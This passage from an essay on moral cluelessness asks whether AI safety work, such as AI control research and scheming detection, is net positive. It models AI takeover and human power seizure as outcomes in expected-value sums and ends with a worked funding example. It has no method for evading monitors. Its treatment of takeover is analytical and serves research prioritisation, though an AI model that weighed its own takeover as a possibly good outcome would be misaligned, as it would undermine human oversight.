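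If *H* were 50, the break-even probability would be 67%, so the funder would go ahead in either case and the study would be useless. Research on *p* is therefore useful only when the break-even probability lies inside the range of estimates and the study could move the estimate across it. For many projects, better evidence about the size of the harms may be more useful than better evidence about their frequency.

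### "Worse than 51/49"

When Wiblin asked whether the odds for a typical project were nearer 60/40 or 51/49, Karnofsky said he thought they were "worse than 51/49". He meant closer to even, not that most projects do harm, since he added that the odds tend towards "50+ε%" as people learn of more considerations.

His example was research on detecting whether an AI is scheming against its developers. It might succeed, but it might also draw people away from another approach that would have worked, or make companies confident enough to go ahead when they shouldn't. He thinks the odds that bednets do good rather than harm are equally close to 50/50 when judged by their effects on all future generations. He says people who want to be fairly sure of doing good should aim at something smaller in scope, such as farm animal welfare or global poverty. Schmied's 60% for AI safety as a whole doesn't contradict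 him, because the combined effect of many projects can have a more certain sign than the effect of any one of them.

Karnofsky still works in the field because of the stakes. If the odds are 50.5 to 49.5 and harms are as large as benefits, a project is worth 1% of *B*, which is a great deal if *B* is the long-run future of humanity. He thinks AI is probably the most valuable cause to work on, but not by orders of magnitude, because the sign is so uncertain. He has a large financial interest in Anthropic, since his wife is its president and a co-founder.

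At a 49.5% chance of harm, Karnofsky's argument works only if *H* is less than about 2% larger than *B*. At a 30% chance, *H* could be more than twice *B* and still leave a positive expected value. Nobody can estimate the ratio of harms to benefits for AI safety work to within 2%, so anyone who accepts Karnofsky's odds needs another reason to expect a positive result.

### An intervention with two signs

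Greaves and MacAskill doubt that the case for AI safety is defeated by the rule DiGiovanni uses, that one option is better than another only if it wins under every reasonable estimate. On very pessimistic assumptions, there will be 10¹⁴ future people, the risk of catastrophe from AI is 0.001%, and $1 billion of spending reduces that risk by only 0.001% in relative terms. The spending would then save 10,000 lives in expectation, or 0.001 per $100, which is less than bednets save. They don't think any reasonable set of estimates includes one that low, though they are more confident that it would be unreasonable as a single best guess.

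Their example makes the benefit very small but never negative. DiGiovanni replies that they understate how badly such work could backfire. His example is AI control, research on keeping AI systems from doing damage even if their goals are bad. He considers four long-run outcomes, in which permanent power goes to AIs that have disempowered humans, to relatively benevolent humans, to relatively malevolent humans, or to none of these. To calculate the intervention's value, he multiplies the change in each outcome's probability by that outcome's value and adds the four results.

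In one version, control work makes AI takeover 2 percentage points less likely. Benevolent human rule becomes 1 point more likely, malevolent rule 0.1 points and the catch-all 0.9 points. On DiGiovanni's scale, these futures are worth 0.7 (takeover), 2.0 (benevolent), −0.2 (malevolent) and 0 (catch-all). The total is

−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2.0 − 0.001 × 0.2 = +0.0058.

Benevolent human rule might be worth only 0.2, for example if humans are unusually stubborn and AIs would reflect more or cooperate better. The total is then −0.0122. DiGiovanni gives two more pairs of estimates in which changing the assumptions reverses the sign.

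| What changes | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a future under benevolent humans | 2.0: total +0.0058 | 0.2: total −0.0122 |
| Effect on the chance of AI takeover | Falls by 0.5 points: total +0.0005 | Rises by 0.5 points: total −0.0045 |
| What replaces the takeovers that control work prevents | Benevolent rule: total +0.0010 | Mostly the catch-all: total −0.0003 |

Even someone who is sure that AI takeover is worse than human rule needs to know that control work makes takeover less likely and that its side effects don't outweigh the gain. DiGiovanni concludes that control work is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, nor exactly as good. He doesn't favour inaction, because this rule gives no more reason to do nothing than to act.

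He says he made the numbers up to show that nothing justifies narrower ranges. The model's weakness is that it treats the ranges as independent, which allows combinations that nobody would defend. Taking the extremes of every range at once gives totals from −0.085 to +0.092. The highest total requires control work to make AI takeover *more* likely, because that case assumes takeover has positive value and malevolent human rule becomes much less likely.

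Research doesn't necessarily help someone who accepts DiGiovanni's rule decide what to do. Suppose they would otherwise choose a project worth between −10 and +20, and after a year's thought they find one worth between +1 and +5. The new project is certain to help, but it isn't better than the old one under every estimate, so the rule gives them no reason to switch. DiGiovanni allows in *Cluelessness* that some people may find cautious options justified, such as saving money until the situation is clearer.

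### Acting on a best guess

The sceptic's reply to cluelessness is to settle on the best numbers one can and act on them. Greaves allowed that this may be correct, but looked for alternatives. According to *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen goes further and suggests that the reply is naive, because no single number can reasonably summarise such deep uncertainty.

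Defenders of best guesses reply that the demand for justification is too strict. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares worries about cluelessness with radical scepticism, such as doubt that the external world exists. People who gave up every conclusion they couldn't prove to a sceptic would have almost no beliefs left. West's bound on the chance of a flip also supports acting on best guesses, since it suggests when to stop looking for new considerations.

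This is a good reply to someone who asks for proof. It is weaker against DiGiovanni, who asks only for a reason to prefer one estimate over its rivals. Defenders of best guesses point out that a funder must do something, but that doesn't make any particular guess reasonable.

Other replies accept ranges and change the rule for comparing them. Aldred and Tremlett describe two of these from the competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Elliott Thornley would rule out options that aren't best under at least one estimate, and choose one that is uniquely best under at least one. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, objected that such an option might look terrible under the other estimates. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best by one estimate, while leaving to campaign for a pause might be best by another.

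Magnus Vinding proposes a rule that lets preferences come in degrees. The score for comparing two options is the difference between the midpoints of their ranges divided by the sum of their half-widths. Doing nothing is valued at exactly zero, so the score for control work is the midpoint of its range divided by its half-width. DiGiovanni's six totals run from −0.0122 to +0.0058, which gives a score of −0.36, a moderate preference for doing nothing. The extremes of his ranges, −0.085 and +0.092, give +0.04, a very slight preference for control work. This reversal supports Clifton's objection that the boundaries of such ranges are too fuzzy for the rule to guide action.

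### A worked example

Imagine a foundation considering a $2 million campaign for a state law that would require AI companies to let outside inspectors test their largest models before release. The foundation first decides to judge the law by its effect on deaths and damage from AI within 20 years. It sets the average benefit at 100 units if the law helps, without subtracting for the chance of harm, so that it doesn't count that chance twice. It could instead spend the money on training inspectors, which it is confident is worth 4 units.

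The campaign has an 80% chance of making no difference, because the bill may fail or companies may accept inspections anyway. For the other 20%, the foundation needs a range for *p*. It starts with the pooled rates of 21% to 32%, which fit this case because every programme behind them was classified as either helpful or harmful. But those rates come mostly from shorter horizons, and the history of AI safety gives little reassurance, so the foundation raises and widens the range to 25–45%.

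It then estimates *H*. A clumsy law might do about 75 units of harm before the legislature amended it. A law that gave false reassurance, or started a political backlash that blocked later rules, might do 150. The value of the campaign is 0.2 × ((1 − *p*) × 100 − *pH*). With *p* at 35% and *H* at 100, that is 0.2 × (65 − 35) = 6 units.

The foundation also considers a law that expires after five years unless the legislature renews it. It guesses that expiry would end half of the harmful laws after they had done a third of their harm, reducing *H* by a third, and a tenth of the good laws after they had delivered a third of their benefit, reducing *B* to about 93. Each cell shows the campaign's value without the expiry clause, then with it.

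| Harm if the law does harm | *p* = 25% | *p* = 35% | *p* = 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 11.3 → 11.5 | 7.8 → 8.6 | 4.3 → 5.8 |
| 100 | 10.0 → 10.7 | 6.0 → 7.5 | 2.0 → 4.3 |
| 150 | 7.5 → 9.0 | 2.5 → 5.1 | −2.5 → 1.3 |

The expiry clause improves the result in all nine cases, so even someone who follows DiGiovanni's rule and accepts these ranges should prefer the campaign with the clause. The campaign does worse than the training in three of the nine cases without the clause, and in one with it. Because of that one remaining case, DiGiovanni's rule ranks neither option above the other.

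A foundation that acts on its best guess has to weight the cases. With equal weights, the campaign with the clause is worth 7.1 units on average, well above the training programme's 4. The foundation could first pay for a study of how similar laws turned out, but the results would change its decision only if they pointed to the bottom right-hand case, where training is better by 2.7 units. The chance of that is one in nine, so even a perfect study would be worth only 0.3 units, or about $150,000 at the training programme's cost of $500,000 a unit.

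The foundation decides to fund the campaign with the expiry clause and to pay for a study only if it costs much less than $150,000. If legislators later removed the clause, the average value would fall to 5.4 units, still more than the training would achieve, so the foundation would continue.
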